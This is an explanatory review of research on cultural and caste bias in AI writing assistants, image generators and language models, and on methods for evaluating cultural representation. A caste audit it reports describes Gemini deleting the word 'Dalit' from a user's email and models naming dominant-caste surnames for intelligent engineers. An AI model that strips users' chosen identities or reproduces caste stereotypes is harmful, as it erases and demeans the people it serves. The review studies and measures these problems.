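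The figures on corrections are weak evidence of extra work. Agarwal and colleagues report a significant gap between 63.5% and 59.4%, but they tested it on 100 random resamples of the same data, and drawing more resamples can make almost any gap look significant. The percentages varied by 4 to 5 points between resamples, so a 4-point gap could easily be chance. Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026), in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, adapted the experiment for 149 people and found similar rates of correction in the two countries. They confirmed that Indians relied more on the AI, which supplied 44% of their text compared with 18% of the Americans'. The firmest finding about unequal benefit is therefore that Indians saved about as much time as Americans but let the model write more of their text.

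### How alike the essays became

Agarwal and colleagues paired every Indian essay with every American essay on the same topic and calculated the cosine similarity of their embeddings, as some résumé screeners do. The average similarity was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 when both groups used it, a rise of a little under half the typical spread between pairs. The significance test treated all the pairs as independent, although each Indian essay appeared in 29 of them, so the result is less certain than the test implies.

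Essays also became more alike within each country, so some of the rise in similarity between the countries may come from everyone accepting the same stock phrases. To see which country's writing moved more towards the other's, the researchers compared essays written with AI in one country with unaided essays from the other. AI brought Indian essays closer to unaided American ones by 0.22 standard deviations, and American essays closer to unaided Indian ones by 0.12. This suggests a modest pull towards American writing, though Indians' heavier use of the AI could explain part of the difference.

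Vocabulary followed the same pattern. Without AI, Indians used a smaller variety of words than Americans, relative to the length of their texts. With AI, the Indians' variety rose to about the Americans' level, which did not change. A teacher might call that an improvement, so it is hard to tell from a measure of style whether something has been lost.

The researchers also trained a simple classifier to tell from an essay's embedding whether an Indian or an American had written it. They repeatedly trained it on all but a twentieth of the essays and tested it on the rest, holding back a different twentieth each time. It was 90.6% accurate on essays written without AI and 83.5% accurate on those written with it, so most essays still showed signs of where their writers came from.

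On the emails alone, the classifier's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, little better than the 55% it would have scored on the emails written with AI by always answering "Indian". Requests for leave don't usually mention festivals or regional dishes, so this drop is the best evidence that the suggestions changed more than the subject matter. However, it comes from only 65 emails, and office phrases such as "finds you well" are not especially American. Corrected grammar probably isn't the main cause, because errors counted by a grammar checker fell by similar amounts in both countries.

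### Diwali, biryani and offensive-content filters

One participant who wrote without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi at Diwali, lighting earthen lamps and honouring cows. Another, who had AI suggestions, also mentioned lamps and fireworks but called Diwali a time for "family gatherings and joyous celebrations". A participant writing without AI about biryani, a spiced rice dish, described cooking it in the style of Malabar, in southern India, with nutmeg, and eating it with lemon pickle and date chutney. A participant with suggestions praised the dish's "rich flavors and spices" and wrote that it melted in the mouth.

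Different people wrote the two essays in each pair, and the researchers chose the essays as illustrations, so nobody knows what the second writer would have written without suggestions. Suggestions did not always remove detail. One participant who received them described offering a special dish to the gods at Ugadi, a southern Indian new year festival, before the family ate it.

A filter for offensive content would not flag these suggestions. It checks each text separately for things like slurs, threats and demeaning claims, and "family gatherings" is harmless and true of Diwali. Suppose that 60 of every 100 people writing about Diwali would mention a religious ritual unaided, but only 40 do so with suggestions. No single essay would reveal the change, because 40 of the unaided writers would have left rituals out too. Detecting it requires comparing many essays written with and without the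 tool. A matched-pair test could also miss the problem. If an Indian and an American type the same words, they can get the same suggestion, and the test would record equal treatment even though the suggestion suits one of them better.

There is much less evidence that suggestions changed people's choice of subject. Three Indians with AI named sushi as their favourite food, and none without AI did. The share who chose Christmas rose only slightly, from 12.5% to 13.9%. Agarwal and colleagues report that the share choosing an Indian public figure fell from 54% to 44%, but the list of choices in their appendix gives 23 out of 36, or 64%. They seem to have reached 44% by counting each Indian name once, however many people chose it.

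### Is a change of style a harm?

Participants could reject any suggestion, and they passed over nearly nine in ten. Some people also want to sound more American, for example when writing to an American employer. *Research Borderlands* (2025), a study of academic writing, notes that help adapting to a research community's style may lower barriers for people less fluent in English. A tool that does this at a writer's request serves that writer well.

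Accepting a suggestion is a weaker kind of choice, though, because the writer compares the phrase on the screen with the effort of typing another and may not think about style at all. In their experiment, Gao and colleagues showed some participants a chart of values attributed to the AI, such as how it ranked family, work and religion, before they wrote. These participants took 24% of their text from the AI, compared with 36% for people who saw no chart, and their essays were less alike. This suggests that some people accept suggestions out of habit, although the chart may instead have made them distrust the tool. But when participants first answered questions about their own values, the chart did not significantly reduce their reliance on the AI.

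A group can lose something that no member decided to give up, even if every writer is content. If most descriptions of a festival become generic, readers elsewhere learn less about it, and developers may train later models on the blander text. Nobody has yet shown this happening over years. *AI与人* (刘, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article on the debate, cites the anthropologist Alberto Acerbi's view that small new cultures keep emerging even as some broad measures of diversity decline. It adds that people now avoid words that sound machine-written.

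### Evidence from other kinds of writing

The participants in India and the United States wrote very short texts for strangers and received $2 each, so they had a reason to finish quickly. They might have taken more care over a letter to a relative. But larger collections of text suggest that the effect isn't limited to such tasks. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) studied more than 880,000 texts and found that when language models polished or rewrote them, the main content survived but the variance in the complexity of the writing fell by 21% to 50%.

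*Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) found that research abstracts have carried weaker traces of their authors' native languages since language models came into use. The traces weakened much further when a model rewrote every abstract, but that overstates the present effect, because not all researchers use a model and many who do probably use it selectively.

A randomised trial by Contractor and Reyes (2026), *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found no such effect. In the trial, 211 American undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study a technical subject and write an essay of about 500 words. Essays by students allowed to use AI were no more alike than the other students' essays. However, about 30% of the students allowed to use AI didn't use it, and those who did most often asked it to explain concepts, whereas participants in the India experiment were shown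 suggested phrases as they typed. The trial was also limited to a single American college, so it provides little evidence about differences between cultures.

How people use the tool may matter as much as whether they use it. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) examined 6,875 essays and found that AI made some features of their structure more alike but increased the variety of perspectives. When given more specific instructions, the same model made the depth of argument more varied instead of less. Lee (2026), in *AI로 쓴 글은 왜 다 비슷할까*, describes a meta-analysis of 19 studies of people creating things with AI. It found a small but statistically significant overall increase in similarity.

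### Would a better or local model help?

SmarterArticles' *Kindly Do the Needful* (2026) reports on a study by Navneet, Chandra and Zhang of how models process Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English. On average, the models removed about 10% of the idioms, politeness conventions and other markers of these varieties. Mistral-7B removed 20.5% and Qwen3-8B only 3.5%, so a developer could reduce this loss considerably by choosing a different model.

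A model adapted for India did not help much. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) compared essays by 115 Indians, some of whom had suggestions from GPT-4o and some from Sarvam-M, an Indian model. The average similarity to unaided Indian essays was 0.559 with GPT-4o and 0.575 with Sarvam-M. Sarvam-M usually suggested Diwali instead of Christmas but described it in similarly generic terms, and it suggested a barbecue for India's Independence Day. When the researchers told it that the user was Indian, its first suggestions always named Indian foods, festivals or people, but the descriptions stayed generic and the similarity rose only to 0.578.

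This may not be fully independent of the first experiment, because the unaided and GPT-4o groups are the same sizes as that experiment's Indian groups and could be the same people. Sarvam-M is also an adaptation of a Mistral model, so the comparison doesn't show what a model trained from the start on plenty of Indian writing would do. Changing the language may not be enough either. *Which India Survives Translation?* (2026) cites a study in which model-generated stories had less culturally specific detail in Indian languages than in English.

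An experiment with Japanese and American office workers suggests that the problem is a mismatch between writer and model, whichever country the model's style comes from. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) had 175 people write to a supervisor in their own language, first unaided and then with a direct AI draft and an indirect one. They counted apologies, hedges and similar markers per 100 words. The direct draft lowered the Japanese participants' count by 3.7, and the indirect draft raised the Americans' count by 4.9. Drafts that matched a group's usual style changed its count by about 0.5 or less.

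On average, at least 87% of the words in the final emails came from the draft, so a mismatched draft was almost bound to cause a larger change. The researchers had also picked the drafts that differed most in style. When they generated candidates with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the emails were more indirect when the prompts were in Japanese than when they were in English (10.5 markers per 100 words compared with 7.8). Newer models thus adjust their style somewhat to the language of the request, but this would not help an Indian who writes in English, since the language alone doesn't distinguish them from an American.

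## South Asian participants' judgements of AI images

The writing experiments measured cultural loss mainly with similarity scores and word counts. Researchers can also ask people to judge how a model depicts their own culture. Qadri, Shelby and colleagues did this for image generators in South Asia in *AI's Regimes of Representation* (2023), and later studies there have extended their method.

### Focus groups in 2023

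The four researchers, all at Google, recruited 36 people who knew Pakistan (15), India (13) or Bangladesh (8) well. Seventeen were academics, nine worked in museums, the arts or similar fields, and ten drew on their experience of the culture. Each attended two 90-minute discussions with people from the same country.

In the first discussion, participants talked about good and bad portrayals of their cultures in the media and in AI images. They then suggested prompts, which the researchers developed into a set of 120. The researchers reworded prompts that might fail for reasons unrelated to culture, such as "A day in Lahore", which could produce pictures of daylight. They ran each prompt on two of four models (DALL-E, Stable Diffusion, and Google's Imagen and Parti) and kept the first two images from each. In the second discussion, three weeks later, each participant reviewed the images from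 four or five prompts and described what the models had done well and poorly, without a rating scale or a list of faults to look for.

Qadri and colleagues grouped the problems participants found into three kinds. In one kind, the model did not recognise the subject. For example, DALL-E drew a lone man who looked like a North Indian monarch when prompted with "Heer Ranjha", a famous love story about a couple from rural Punjab. Participants found this kind of failure especially frustrating because they had seen the models imitate Monet and Picasso convincingly.

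Models also defaulted to dominant groups. The prompt "A photo of a house of worship" produced churches that looked American. Prompts about India's neighbours often produced Indian imagery. Pictures of Bangladesh's war of independence showed men in turbans who looked to one participant like Indian soldiers, and pictures for Bangladesh's Language Day, which commemorates the campaign for Bengali, contained Hindi text.

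Finally, models repeated outsiders' clichés about the region. For the prompt "People spending their day in Peshawar", one Pakistani participant had hoped for the city's markets, old frescoes and carved woodwork, but got a dusty street with a few rickshaws.

### Differences that a demographic count misses

One participant, a Dalit academic, saw that the pictures of "Indian cultural dancers" mostly showed upper-caste forms such as Bharatanatyam. Caste is a hereditary social hierarchy, and Dalits belong to the castes that others historically treated as untouchable. She also noticed that the pictures included bhangra, which she described as a men's dance, but not giddha, a women's dance. An auditor who counted nationalities in the pictures would probably have found nothing wrong.

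She found two opposite problems in the images of Dalits. The prompt "Daily life of a Dalit person" produced images of dirt and hardship, with no songs, crafts or celebrations. "A Dalit family celebrating Diwali in their house" produced images of an upper-caste celebration. A count of Dalits could include every person in both sets, since a face does not reveal caste.

Participants noticed similar gaps in religion and class. Pictures of Indian houses of worship mostly showed Hindu ones, and an image of a political protest in Pakistan showed every man in traditional dress, although many Pakistani men wear Western clothes. What participants noticed also depended on their nationality and caste. Bangladeshis and Pakistanis objected more forcefully than Indians to the "Indian" look of supposedly South Asian pictures, and participants from an oppressed caste described clichés about Dalits that others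 did not mention. A panel recruited only by nationality could therefore approve an image that a Dalit viewer would reject.

Counting can detect some of these differences if researchers choose suitable categories. *IndicFairFace* (2026) describes a test of models that match pictures to text, using a collection of faces from across India. In several families of these models, 45% to 50% of the 500 faces the models matched most closely with the idea of an Indian came from Rajasthan, Uttar Pradesh, Tamil Nadu, Puducherry and Gujarat. These five make up about 14% of India's 36 states and territories and have about a third of its population, so they were overrepresented by either measure, though less so by population. The north-east, the Himalayan region and the islands were largely absent.

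### Thick evaluation

*The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (Qadri, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) follows Qadri's earlier study of the images by examining how people judge them. The term "thick" comes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A thin description of a wink records that somebody closed one eye, while a thick description explains what the wink meant to the people involved. Similarly, a thick evaluation records why people judge an image as they do and where they disagree.

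This time 37 people took part, 15 from India and 11 each from Pakistan and Sri Lanka. They wrote their own prompts, commented on the images alone and then discussed them in workshops lasting about four hours. The researchers sorted the comments into five dimensions:

- **Incorrectness** concerns things with one right form, such as Sri Lanka's Lotus Tower.
- **Missingness** is the absence of things people expect, such as beaches in pictures of an island.
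- **Specificity** is whether details belong to the right subculture, such as a Marathi rather than a northern sari.
- **Coherence** is whether the parts of a picture fit together. One image showed people boating at a Sikh temple, which a participant said never happens.
- **Connotation** is what a picture suggests. Giving every Pakistani man a beard, for example, repeats a Western stereotype.

One Sri Lankan participant gave a picture of a new year celebration two out of five. With only that score, the developer would know that the picture was poor and could check whether the next model did better, but would not know what to change. The participants' comments are more useful. They said that the lanterns looked Chinese, nothing in the picture symbolised the Sinhalese new year, the mother looked European, and a boy seemed to be wearing a sari. The missing symbols might call for more pictures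 of the festival in the training data. The boy's sari suggests that the model had confused who wears what, which more pictures of lamps or food would not correct.

The comments also reveal a possible disagreement that an average score would hide. One participant objected that the clothes were Tamil. Sri Lankan Tamils celebrate their new year at the same time, so a Tamil viewer might find the clothes right and give the picture four. The average would then be three, a score that neither viewer gave. The developer could learn from their reasons that the two viewers had different celebrations in mind, and that a more specific prompt might satisfy both.

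Qadri and colleagues think simple measures may suit incorrectness, since a picture of the Lotus Tower either resembles the tower or doesn't, but they object to using the same measures for social meaning. A participant from Kashmir explained why a general rule about diversity would fail there. Including women in hijabs might make a picture more diverse in a Western country, but most Kashmiris are Muslim, so she also wanted to see Muslim women without hijabs and women of other faiths.

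Thick evaluation also has weaknesses. Some participants could say only that a picture had the wrong "vibe", which gives engineers little guidance. Discussion can fill gaps in people's knowledge, as when participants from Lahore or Karachi learned how people elsewhere in Pakistan celebrate the spring festival of Nauroz. But discussion can also lead people to defer to a confident speaker. Collecting individual comments first, as this study did, lets researchers see whose views changed.

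### Evidence on newer image models

The models in the 2023 study are now very old. Some of the best numbers on later models come from *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers held workshops with eight people from Kerala and nine from Tamil Nadu, two states in southern India, and with ten blind or partially sighted people in the United Kingdom. Participants discussed what made a picture of an object acceptable, and the researchers turned their comments into short lists of yes-or-no criteria. One criterion for the mridangam, a drum used in South Indian classical music, was the black disc on its drumhead, which affects its tone.

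The researchers then checked 50 pictures of each object, made by five models from 2025 or earlier. The share that met every criterion was 18% for pallanguzhi (a board game), 12% for the white and gold Kasavu saree, 10% for the mridangam and 0% for the chundan vallam (a racing boat).

A picture fails if it misses a single criterion, so these figures make the models look worse than their results on a typical criterion would. If a model met each of ten criteria 90% of the time, independently, only 35% of its pictures would pass. Some mistakes were more serious than others. None of the mridangams drawn by DALL-E 3, Flux.1 Dev or the Stable Diffusion models had the black disc, whereas OpenAI's GPT Image-1 failed mainly because it decorated the drum's body with unusual patterns. A better model can therefore remove a serious error even if its pictures still fail.

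Average scores can hide how poorly models handle particular subjects. *Culture in Action* (2025) compared pictures of social activities in 16 countries. Alibaba's Qwen-Image scored 0.60 for faithfulness in the richer "Global North" countries and 0.55 in the Global South, a fairly small gap. But the models as a group did best on activities common everywhere, such as eating or going to concerts, and worst on those tied to a culture, such as celebrations. *DRISHTIKON* (2025) found that accuracy also varies within India. Models that answer questions about pictures did better on Kerala, Gujarat and West Bengal than on Mizoram or Lakshadweep.

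### Tests for caste stereotypes

Singh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Categories of Caste*, tested whether Gemini 2.5 Flash Image links names to caste. They chose 16 names, some typical of upper or lower castes, some with surnames that several castes share, and some with no surname. The prompts covered food, education, neighbourhood, migration, worship and work. For each of these six topics, the model drew every person alone once and every possible pair twice, in different situations, producing 256 images per topic and 1,536 in all.

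In pictures of neighbourhoods, a woman with an upper-caste name stood smiling in a clean street with flowers, while a person with a lower-caste name held a broom in a dirty one. A banner in another picture labelled the area a colony for a particular lower-caste community, which the prompt had not mentioned. Gemini also added Hindu gods to the backgrounds of some homes, schools and workplaces. Omitting the surname from the prompt did not reliably prevent such assumptions. The model showed one person without a surname making pottery, a trade associated with caste, in a village.

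Singh and colleagues interpreted the images closely but did not count how often each pattern occurred, and they generated only one image of each person or pair per prompt. Some results are hard to classify, such as the images of one person without a surname in a college-level classroom and another leading a prayer. The researchers see these images too as part of a caste hierarchy, in which the model assigns each person a worth relative to others. They may be right, but their interpretation is difficult to disprove because it fits both a labourer and a prayer leader. Generating 50 images for each name and counting how many show a broom would be a firmer test. Other researchers can't repeat the experiment exactly, because Singh and colleagues withheld the names to protect people who have them.

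Language models show similar associations. *How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (Center for the Study of Organized Hate, 2026) describes an audit of Grok, Gemini and Claude. All three gave surnames associated with dominant castes, such as Sharma, when asked to name the most intelligent engineer in an office. Grok answered "Ramesh Valmiki" when asked to name someone doing "manual scavenging", the removal of human waste by hand. Valmiki is a surname historically tied to communities forced into that work. None of the models refused to answer or pointed out that India has outlawed the work.

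The audit also found a harm that a test for insults would miss. When a man introduced himself as a Dalit researcher and asked for a more professional email, Gemini deleted the word "Dalit", which many people choose as a political identity. Claude kept the word in one biography and deleted it from another, while Grok usually kept it. A general preference for neutral wording could produce such deletions without hostility to Dalits. The audit gives examples but no rates, so it cannot show which model does this most.

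These examples don't show that caste affects every task. Roy, Majumdar and Deb found little or no caste bias when four models assessed résumés with Indian surnames. A model may associate Sharma with engineers when it has to invent a name, and still judge an engineer called Valmiki by his qualifications. Seth, Choudhary and colleagues point out in *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* that researchers have mostly measured such bias with single responses and concentrated on identities important in the Global North, such as race and gender. This gap in evidence matters because India is OpenAI's second-largest market (Christopher, 2025, *OpenAI è molto popolare in India*).

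Some evidence suggests that developers can reduce caste bias once they measure it. *AMBEDKAR* (2025) describes a method that adjusts a language model's text as the model generates it. The method lowered caste bias scores in several models, from GPT-2 to OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B. Without it, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 still favoured dominant castes. The scores cover associations between castes and descriptions, so they don't measure whether a Dalit user would find the text accurate or respectful.

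### Small samples and who speaks for a community

Each participant in the 2023 study by Qadri and colleagues saw 16 to 20 images, far too few to estimate how often a model fails. The researchers agree, and say they wanted to discover kinds of failure that larger tests could then measure, not to evaluate the models systematically. This is a good defence, because a larger sample would not have helped if nobody in it knew which castes perform which dances. Work by Johnson and colleagues shows how a small workshop can lead to a quantitative study.

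The choice of participants is a more serious problem. Everyone had to speak English, nearly half were academics, and the researchers did not recruit systematically by caste, class or ethnic group. They acknowledge that their participants may largely come from the urban upper classes. Much of the detailed evidence about Dalits comes from one person. The researchers also selected the images, which is why they call the study "community-centered rather than participatory".

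They reply that no definition of a community can include everyone equally. Narrowing the group from South Asians to Indians to Dalits still leaves differences of region, gender and class. They ask researchers to watch for these differences instead of seeking a perfectly representative panel. That is reasonable, but developers still need to know when to stop recruiting. One practical rule would be to keep adding groups until new participants stop finding new kinds of failure.

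*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) takes another approach, so far tested only with disability organisations in Kenya and the United States. In each community, a designated leader consults members and assembles 400 photographs that show how the community wants others to see it. The leader then rates about 300 AI images from 1 to 5, and the researchers train a model to predict the ratings. These models matched the leaders' ratings significantly better than standard image measures did, but this shows only how well they imitate the leaders. A member who disagrees has no influence on the score unless the leader took that view into account.

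### The cost of asking people

Paying participants need not be prohibitively expensive. In *Going PLACES*, Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) had 524 people in Ghana, Nigeria and the Indian states of Karnataka and Punjab search for harmful AI images, and they collected 26,139 examples. Participants were paid an average of $120 to $150 each, which comes to roughly $63,000 to $79,000 in total, or about $3 or less per example. Supervisors, researchers' time and computing would add to this. At the same rate per community, paying participants in 1,000 communities would cost $16 million to $20 million, which a large AI company could afford but a small deployer could not.

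The work can also distress the people who do it. In Punjab, the researchers paid for access to a counsellor, and roughly 39% of the students used it. Looking for harmful images is more distressing than reviewing pictures of festivals, but people who review stereotypes of their own group may also need support.

Qadri and colleagues concede in their 2025 study that thick evaluation is slow and hard to generalise. They argue that this difficulty is itself evidence about culture, because a method that gave the same answer everywhere would be measuring something other than culture. This explains why one global score is inadequate, but a company that releases several models a year still needs a way to repeat the evaluation.

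Johnson and colleagues tried to automate the repetition by having GPT-4o apply the criteria from their workshops. It agreed with the researchers' overall verdicts on 78% to 88% of the images, depending on the object. But most of the images were bad, so for each of the four South Indian objects, a judge that rejected every image would have agreed with the researchers at least as often as GPT-4o did. GPT-4o also passed 17% of the racing boat images, although none deserved to pass. It was much better at judging some criteria than others, so a developer could automate the reliable ones and leave shapes and spatial arrangements to people.

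Developers could also save money by consulting people mainly about subjects on which models are least reliable. When GPT-4o generated criteria for the Kasavu saree, they largely matched those from the workshop. Its criteria for a braille notetaker, however, required a visual display, which is useless to a blind person. A developer can tell these cases apart only by checking some of the criteria with people who know the objects.

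### From conflicting judgements to an engineering decision

Participants in the rubric workshops disagreed on a third of the images. Johnson and colleagues therefore left out heavily contested criteria and kept the five to ten features that people agreed were essential. Verdicts based on these criteria matched the majority's view on more than 80% of the workshop images, though the researchers had used the same discussions to write the criteria. They describe dropping the contested criteria as a value judgement.

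The method works better for images of a racing boat than for images of a person. In the 2025 workshop in Pakistan, one participant thought pictures of Pakistani women should show traditional dress because it represents the culture. Another objected that all the pictures showed the same culture and suggested that one in four could show "a woman from a modern society". If the developer dropped clothing from the criteria because participants disagreed about it, a model could show every woman in traditional dress and still pass.

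Developers could turn the second participant's suggestion into a test of the whole set of pictures, checking that at least one in four shows a woman in Western clothes, and let users ask for something more specific. Scoring each picture separately can't test this, because every picture could be acceptable while the set is too uniform. Someone still has to choose the proportion, and Qadri and colleagues leave open how developers should use the results of thick evaluation.

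Participants' reasons can sometimes narrow the disagreement. The woman who defended traditional dress also said she saw Pakistani women in Western clothes but would expect traditional clothes in a bazaar. Her comment suggests making clothing depend on the place in the prompt, so that pictures of a bazaar would mostly show traditional dress and those of an office could show more variety.

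## Design principles for culturally sensitive systems

Dressing people differently in pictures of a bazaar and an office settles one disagreement about one kind of image. A company that serves many cultures has to make such decisions repeatedly, often about more important matters than clothing. Six principles can guide it: define the use and the people affected, involve those people early, test in their languages, let users state their context, monitor what happens, and be willing not to deploy. All six involve trade-offs, and the evidence for some is much stronger than for others.

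### Define the use and the people affected

A team should begin by writing down the task, everyone it affects and what would count as harm to each of them. It should do this before choosing a model, because Mekky and colleagues found that the fairest model for one task can be the least fair for another.

*ECHO* (Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali) turns this step into a procedure. A language model first proposes a list of people and organisations with a stake in the system, and the team prunes it. The team then writes short stories, again with a language model's help, in which each stakeholder deals with a system that has a particular bias, such as training data that leave out part of the population. Participants read a story and choose up to two likely harms from a list. Finally, the team makes a table with a row for each stakeholder and a column for each bias, and fills each cell with the harms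 that at least half the participants chose, or the most popular ones if none reached half.

The researchers tested ECHO on disease diagnosis and hiring, using 40 stories and answers from ChatGPT-4 and 251 students, mostly from computer science and related subjects. When a diagnostic model was too simple to fit its data, 80% of respondents expected worse health for the patient. When it relied on a poor proxy measure, 79% expected stereotyping of the patient's social group, a harm that a developer thinking only about misdiagnosis might have missed.

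However, each story had only about 16 responses, and the pattern of harms differed between biases at the 5% significance level for only one of the eight combinations of stakeholder and field. The students also had to imagine being developers or running a hospital, and some chose "technology-facilitated violence" for stories that contained no violence. The table therefore shows what these students expected, which may differ from what such systems do.

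A team also has to examine its own assumptions. *Measuring the Machine*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Sydney, argues that models, people and institutions continually shape one another's values, and asks evaluators to map these influences in four steps. First, they set out the worldview from which they judge the system. Second, they state a hypothesis and mark what they can and cannot observe. Third, they list their proxies, such as survey answers that stand in for values, and decide how to weight different prompts. Finally, they check whether the results look reasonable, agree with other evidence, contain anomalies and fit the hypothesis.

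The thesis includes a test built this way from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. The evaluator asks a model each survey question in several wordings and records the probability of each answer. The evaluator then averages over the wordings, corrects for the model's general preference for certain answer words, and compares the result with the spread of answers in each country. The thesis reports results for PaLM, a 2022 Google model. PaLM's answers on whether people would object to gay neighbours were closest to those in Russia and Vietnam and furthest from those in the Netherlands. The thesis also examines early GPT-3 and automated house valuations.

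Neither framework has been tested in the most useful way, by comparing teams that used it to build something with teams that did not. Their main drawback is the time they take. ECHO's participants needed a one-hour lecture before they could start, and teams have to start the work again for each new use.

### Involve people before the design is fixed

Participants can change the most before anyone has chosen the model, the languages or the measure of success. Tantalaki and colleagues point out that fundamental changes become harder as a project commits its resources. The evidence for involving people comes mainly from faults that developers had overlooked, such as the black disc missing from the mridangam in workshops run by Johnson and colleagues. There is much less evidence on whether early involvement reduces harm once people are using a system.

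Community participation can also leave design questions open. *LIVS* (2025) describes a set of preferences about images of public spaces, collected with local communities and used to fine-tune an image model. Participants gave a neutral verdict in roughly half of the comparisons between images. The paper attributes this to persistent tensions between local needs, though some participants may have seen no important difference between the two images.

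Participation can be a formality. A company can hold a workshop after signing the contract, change nothing, and cite the workshop in response to complaints. To make this harder, the team can publish a list of the decisions that are still open before the first meeting. Afterwards it can publish what participants asked for, what it changed and why it refused the rest. If several meetings have changed no decision, the team may be ignoring participants, although the original design could also have been unusually good. Participants also need to be paid and provided with interpreters, and the schedule needs to leave the team time to act on what they say.

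### Test in local languages and on real tasks

A system with a translated interface can give very different advice depending on the user's language. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* reports that models rated a friend's depression as more severe, and were more likely to recommend a therapist, when given the same information in English instead of Chinese. The comparison does not show which language produced better advice, so someone with clinical knowledge has to judge the answers in both.

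Uneven training data make such differences likely. *Towards culturally-appropriate AI for health in the majority world* cites an analysis of more than 1,800 datasets in which creators from Africa and South America contributed less than 0.2% of the total. Differences within a language matter too. According to *Implicit bias in digital health*, models reproduce the health attitudes of internet users and of people with more education and income more accurately than those of others. A team that recruits testers online will therefore tend to find the people its model already represents best.

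The work of reviewing a chatbot's answers grows quickly with the number of languages. Asking 100 questions in five languages, six times each, produces 3,000 answers. A clinician who spends two minutes on each will need 100 hours, and much of that work must be repeated whenever the provider changes the model.

### Let users state their context

The easiest way to adapt a model to a culture is cultural prompting, or asking it to answer as a person from a named country would. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg et al., 2023) tested this on five OpenAI models. It used ten survey questions about topics such as happiness, trust and the importance of God, which people in 107 countries and territories had already answered.

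Social scientists use these ten questions to map the world's values. Principal component analysis reduces the ten answers to two scores, each a weighted sum, that together preserve as much of the variation as possible. The horizontal score runs from "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, such as tolerance of diversity. The vertical score runs from traditional to secular values. Each country's average scores set its position on the map.

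The researchers asked each model the same questions, converted its answers into a point in the same way, and measured the straight-line distance from that point to each country's point. For example, a model at (3, 1) would be √(3² + 4²) = 5 units from a country at (0, −3). They averaged over ten wordings of the prompt for every model except GPT-3.

When the prompt named no country, GPT-4o's answers were 0.20 units from Finland's and 4.10 from Jordan's. Telling the model that it was "an average human being" born and living in each country in turn reduced the average distance from 2.42 to 1.57 and moved its answers closer to the real ones for 71% of countries. The same prompt brought answers closer for 78% of countries with GPT-4 and 81% with GPT-4-turbo.

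Jordan's distance fell to 0.36, but Finland's rose to 2.43 and Switzerland's rose from 0.45 to 2.48. GPT-4o's answers for Finland must have moved at least 2.2 units, although a move of 0.2 would have matched the Finns exactly. The instruction to be Finnish apparently produced some kind of caricature.

Tao and colleagues warn that a model's survey answers may not predict how it behaves in ordinary use. The writing experiments in India support this warning, because Sarvam-M's descriptions stayed generic even when it had information that its user was Indian.

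### Unstable measurements

Measurements like these may also depend too much on how researchers ask the questions. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five leading models 180 opinion questions. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for the text of an answer instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved a model's answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the survey's 15 countries.

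A neutral option made an even clearer difference. An earlier study had reported that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries more than in others. Khan and colleagues found a similar ranking when they forced GPT-4o to choose, but when they let it answer "no preference", it did so in every comparison. Researchers could therefore have published opposite findings about the same model, depending on whether they offered a neutral option.

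Agreement on a few values also poorly predicted agreement on the rest. The researchers grouped countries by six standard cultural dimensions, then regrouped them using fewer. With only one or two dimensions, the new groups matched the original ones little better than chance. This held for both human and model answers, so a chatbot that matches a country's views on religion might still misjudge its views on work.

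Cultural prompting did badly in the same study. When the models were prompted to answer as people from a given country, their answers were on average 6.14 times as far from the human answers as the human populations were from each other. An automatically improved prompt reduced this ratio to 1.94. Even with the improved prompt, people from a different country would be a better guide than the model by this measure. But the survey data describe whole populations, so the study is probably comparing a model's single answers with national averages. A real person's answers would also differ somewhat from their country's average.

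### Cultural prompting in newer models

Replications from 2026 confirm the general lean towards Western values, but not models' precise positions on the cultural map. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) repeated the map test on 12 models. Two refused too many questions to be placed on the map. The other ten, including four from China, landed in the self-expression half. Changing the prompt's tone from neutral to friendly or combative moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.4 units, about as much as GPT-4o's average distance from a country before cultural prompting.

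They also calculated a noise-to-signal ratio for each model and question:

ratio = (variation between runs + variation between wordings) / variation between models

The ratio was above 1 in 42% of cases, meaning the noise exceeded the differences the test was meant to detect. Adding the two kinds of noise exaggerates the problem somewhat, because independent errors partly cancel out. Averaging over many wordings also reduces the noise. Claude Sonnet 4.6's ratio exceeded 1 on only one question in ten, although the researchers could not measure its variation between runs. But when they asked it whether homosexuality is justifiable, 25 of 29 rewordings changed its answer.

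Cultural prompting still helps on average. Eren, Michalak and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, found that it reduced the average map distance for all five open models. With Llama 4, for example, the distance fell from 2.82 to 2.01, and to 0.82 when software searched for a better instruction. The best version of this software outperformed the handwritten prompt for four of the five models, but results for some countries were still poor.

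The benefit of mentioning a country in the prompt depends heavily on what the prompt asks for. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) asked four models 101 survey questions in seven languages, covering 13 countries. At baseline, GPT-5.4's answers differed from human answers by about 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1. Saying "I am from" a country reduced the gap by 0.007. Telling the model to answer as if it were from that country reduced it by 0.031, and asking how someone from there would answer reduced it by 0.073. The gap could not have reached zero because the model gave one answer, while people give many. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, all three wordings reduced the gap by about 0.02.

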